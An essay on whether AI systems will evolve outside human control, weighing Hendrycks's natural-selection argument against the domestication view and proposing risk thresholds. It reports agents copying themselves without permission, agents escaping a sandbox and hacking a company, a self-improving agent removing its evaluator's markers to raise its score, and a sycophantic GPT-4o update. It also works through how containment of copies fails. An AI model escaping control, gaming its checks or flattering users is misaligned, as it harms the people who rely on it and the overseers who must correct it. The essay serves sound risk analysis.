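Domesticated species can also escape human control and become feral, which means they live and breed without people's deliberate support. Gering and colleagues show that this happens often and that feral populations rarely just return to the wild type. Researchers have found genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants in wild populations. Przewalski's horses, long considered wild, turned out to descend from horses that the Botai people domesticated.

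Many feral populations have mixed ancestry. Among 23 plants that became weeds or invaders, about half came from a single domesticated lineage and the rest from crosses. California's wild radish, a cross between the crop and a weed, has heavier fruit than either parent and has displaced both. Gering and colleagues suspect that traits bred for production, such as fast growth, often help in the wild as well. But crosses between farmed and wild fish often do worse than the wild fish, and domestic genes usually make up only 5% to 10% of the total in mixed populations of wolves and wild boar. Researchers also can't estimate how likely an escape is to succeed from the known cases, because the domesticated animals and plants that escaped and died out left no feral populations to study.

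### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

He supports the premise about AI development with Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will differ from one another, new ones will copy or learn from older ones, and some will spread more than others. This is hard to deny, but the conditions are also easy to meet, since his own examples include car designs, languages and musical genres. He answers that many such things are not agents, can't exist without people or don't compete much with people.

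Hendrycks argues that competition will make this selection strong. Companies and armies that let AI make more decisions will, he expects, outperform those that insist on checking everything, so oversight will shrink. He points to the shift from Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which is largely opaque. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems became more selfish.

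He adds that an agent told never to break the law will tend to lose to one told not to get caught, because it has fewer options. Whether it loses depends on enforcement. In the model where lineages face a choice between a task and a rule, those that always broke the rule died out the first time the environment punished them.

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is lions that kill another male's cubs. He argues that an AI system that has become part of a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An AI could also spread by seeming useful when it isn't, for instance by telling users what they want to hear.

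This definition is broad enough to cover an AI that puts somebody out of work by doing the job better, and one that helps other AI systems but not people. Under it, natural selection favours selfishness almost automatically, because selection favours whatever spreads. The alarming conclusion depends on the narrower claim that the agents that spread will deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down.

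Altruism also evolves, so Hendrycks goes through the main reasons for it and argues that none would protect people:

- Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return.
- Kin selection favours relatives, and AI systems are more closely related to each other than to us.
- Selection between groups rewards cooperation inside a group and hostility towards outsiders, and groups made up only of AI would outperform mixed ones.
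- Moral reasoning would help only if moral truths exist, are good for people and actually motivate AI systems.

Hendrycks's argument about kin states Hamilton's rule backwards, although correcting the rule does not change his conclusion. A more serious problem is that kin selection favours copies of the same agent, so it gives two unrelated AI systems no particular reason to side with each other against people.

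### Is AI domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He shows that AI will evolve in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding.

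One argument rests on Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, variation is plentiful and consists mostly of small changes, and offspring inherit only from their parents. On this view, AI development is less Darwinian because developers make large, planned changes and take ideas from competitors, and, most importantly, because people with foresight decide which systems to keep.

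Hendrycks had anticipated this in an appendix. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't useful here, because competition limits what people can choose. A company that selects against a profitable trait may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can favour safety too. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes and regulators impose standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That left them open to surprises,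 such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.

The comparison with airlines works best for failures that customers can see and blame on somebody, such as plane crashes. If an AI adviser gives slightly worse advice because flattery increases sales, a customer may never notice.

The hens also count against part of the argument by Boudry and Friederich, who doubt that selfish AI would have an advantage as long as people's criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. Egg production seems unrelated to aggression, yet selecting for it in shared cages favoured aggressive birds. Breeding can therefore produce unwanted behaviour even when people control reproduction. The hens are not evidence that breeding leads to escape, though, because they attacked each other and not the farmers, and never gained any control over their own breeding.

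Boudry and Friederich recognize that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since a military could breed lethal AI and keep full control of its reproduction. Their main concern is who controls reproduction, and they agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources could become very dangerous. Even then, they think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

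Biologists have also proposed other criteria for domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. An AI system that spreads because it suits its users, without anyone overseeing the whole process, might fall between the two.

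### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They cite digital worlds such as Tierra as evidence that ecosystems produce cheating, parasitism and deception even among very simple programs. They also raise the possibility of a new major evolutionary transition, like the one in which bacteria became parts of cells.

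The members of an ecosystem of this kind would not need to be very intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites the researchers' example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution* (2021) argues similarly that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated.

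This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller and his co-authors think that even the breeder scenario is less safe for AI than it was for animals. Farmers selected for milk, fur or larger seeds, none of which helps an animal or plant escape, and selecting the tamest foxes made them easier to handle. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and a more capable system is better at deceiving people and avoiding control.

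Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years, and they are as easy to control as ever. But a system can't use chess skill to get around a supervisor, as it could use the ability to write software, find security holes and predict what people will do. Boudry's objection is also consistent with the claim that these abilities would help a system escape, since the objection concerns what a system would try to do rather than what it could do.

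By the breeder's equation, how much selection for capability changes controllability depends on how strongly the two are correlated among the variants that developers choose from. If the correlation is negative, selection for capability alone will reduce control. Neither side offers a measurement of it.

### Do limits on copying have to be perfect?

Müller and his co-authors argue that an imperfect limit on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistance. They want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate feral AI would probably breed hardier strains.

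The danger is real, but its likelihood depends on how many copies survive containment and how often a copy changes in a way that lets it escape destruction. Suppose 1,000 identical copies of an agent escape, and each makes three new copies before it stops running. If a containment system destroys 90% of the new copies, each agent leaves 0.3 successors on average. The population falls to 300, then 90, then 27, and the agents make about 4,300 copies in total. If one copy in 100,000 has a change that lets it evade containment, the chance that at least one of the 4,300 has such a change is about 4%.

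If containment destroys only 60% of copies, each agent leaves 1.2 successors on average and the population grows. The agents make about 3.5 million copies in 30 generations, so variants that evade containment are almost certain to appear. Containment that destroys 90% of copies would also very probably fail if a million copies had escaped at the start.

An imperfect limit can therefore still work if it keeps the average number of successors well below one and starts while the population is small. Smallpox was eradicated although vaccination never reached everyone. However, the calculation treats evasion as a rare accident. An agent that understood how containment worked might evade it without needing a lucky change, and then the figure of 1 in 100,000 would be far too low.

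Boudry expects a long arms race, not a catastrophe. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He notes one exception, that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but thinks feral AI would be different because it would face domesticated AI on our side. That could well be right, but the survival of the host species is a low standard of safety, since smallpox killed enormous numbers of people without threatening humanity with extinction.

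### Many breeders, hidden traits and deception

Müller and his co-authors also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy and modify the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement and criminals for attacks.

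Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers produced medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that everything will evolve in one harmful direction. This is a fair reply to the claim that open models are already wild, but it is less reassuring about harm. Farmers who bred from their best-laying hens also chose deliberately, and they got birds that killed each other, which none of them wanted.

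Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that relying on behaviour carries some risk, but says all breeders had to do so until recently. A breeder could miss a fault in one dog out of 10,000 without much harm, but a model may run in millions of copies, so a failure that rare could easily escape testing and still happen many times in use.

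The sharpest disagreement is about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain where selfishness comes from, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish. They also argue that for the process to count as Darwinian, deceptive traits would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to stop them.

The Avida organisms that stopped replicating only when tested were roughly hiding a trait from the test, with no prior motive to do so. The case doesn't transfer directly to AI models, because the organisms reproduced by themselves and gained from copying faster outside the test. For an AI model, something outside the test, such as users' approval or sales, would have to reward the hidden trait.

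Boudry denies that current language models have anything of the kind at stake. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is continuing a story in the style of its training data, and its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. He also distinguishes the persistent drives of evolved animals from the narrow, temporary goals of programs, and says that a language model left alone does nothing until someone prompts it.

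Agents that work on long tasks fit this description less well. A reader commenting under the essay points out that OpenAI agents broke out of a sandbox in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that a system can do harm in pursuit of a task without having evolved a drive to survive. It doesn't refute Boudry on evolution, since nothing suggests that the agents had evolved such a drive.

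He may also overestimate how much selection it would take to produce a harmful disposition. He writes of thousands of generations in one essay and millions of rounds in the other. Building a survival instinct from scratch may take that long, but language models have already learned from human writing how people lie, bargain and protect themselves, so selection may only need to make an existing behaviour more common. In the simulated market for arithmetic, terse, inaccurate agents became dominant within 25 rounds.

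Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. That may be right, but Avida's organisms also passed their test, and they behaved differently outside it. Higher scores are convincing only if behaviour outside the tests improves too.

### How much caution?

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems in tests have copied themselves without permission. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could make evolution possible, and they don't claim that AI is already evolving outside human control. Because of the stakes, they invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration and call for immediate regulation.

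Boudry replies that the precautionary principle has often done harm by ignoring what people lose by going without a technology, for example in the opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice that prevents vitamin A deficiency. The Rio text is milder than either side suggests, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further than that text and say that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry allows for a rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

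They agree on the most dangerous case but differ on how close it is, and presumably on how much to restrict what people do now. Absolute central control of reproduction would be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights at all, because the publisher can't recall downloaded copies.

### Who chooses the models that spread?

The developer of a main commercial model trains and tests each new version, runs the copies on its own or rented computers, and decides when to withdraw it. Domestication describes this arrangement well. With open weights, the developer controls only the first release, and other people's choices then determine which modified versions become common. People still do the copying, so even these models are not feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

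Müller and his co-authors count the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, among the techniques that are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents become parents. He is right that people set the criterion, but one of the agents still raised its score by removing the markers its evaluator checked for.

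A developer that controls how its AI is copied may still not get the behaviour it wants. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

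The update did well in standard tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

Hendrycks had predicted this kind of behaviour two years earlier, reasoning that people reward AI for saying what they believe is right. The episode also weakens Boudry's claim that a model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it misleads people. Users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so answers that pleased users without helping them could become more common in the next version.

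However, this was not natural selection, since most of the change came from gradient training on a reward and people decided to release the model. They reversed the release within days, as the domestication argument would predict, but they could do so because the flattery was blatant enough for users to complain about. A milder version that raised approval by a few percent might have stayed in use.

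Users can also affect how long a model stays in use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people objected. Hendrycks had suggested that AI systems would be harder to remove if people became attached to them. OpenAI still made the decision, but it was less free to choose than a breeder deciding which dogs to keep.

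### Turning the warning into a measurement

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators can't enforce it as it stands. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties. The table applies these properties to three cases.

| Property | Commercial chat model | Open-weight model | Darwin Gödel Machine |
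|---|---|---|---|
| Creates its own copies | No, the developer does | No, its users do | Partly: agents write their successors, but a fixed program runs the search |
| Passes on changes | Through training of the next version | Through modified weights that people share | Through code in the archive |
| Source of variation | The developer | Anyone with the weights | The agents' own edits |
| Source of selection | Tests, user ratings and sales | Downloads, usefulness and the aims of each user | Coding benchmarks |
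| Access to the outside world | Depends on the tools it can use | Depends on who runs it | Limited to its test environment |

All three have some form of inheritance, variation and selection, but none copies itself in the wild without human help. An agent that rented its own servers and installed modified copies of itself there would have all five properties. Rana and Singh consider the assessment urgent because agents can already rewrite their own prompts, skills and memory during a continuous run.

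They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and modified weights. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require independent logs, shutdown tests planned in advance, and signed variants that developers can revoke. Similarly, Müller and his co-authors want to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

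Most of these rules are yes-or-no conditions rather than thresholds on a scale. A natural measure would be the average number of working successors an agent leaves without human help, since a population can sustain itself only if that number is at least one. Evaluators could estimate it in a closed network, with and without containment, and repeat the test for each new model. A low result would not be conclusive if the agent could recognise the test.

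Lineage records would be useful even if no AI ever evolved outside human control. If developers recorded which version each model came from and how it behaved, they could see whether a trait such as flattery was becoming more common across versions, and whether the cause was how they changed the models or which ones they kept. Revocation is harder to enforce, because it stops a modified copy only on computers whose owners check whether the copy has been revoked.
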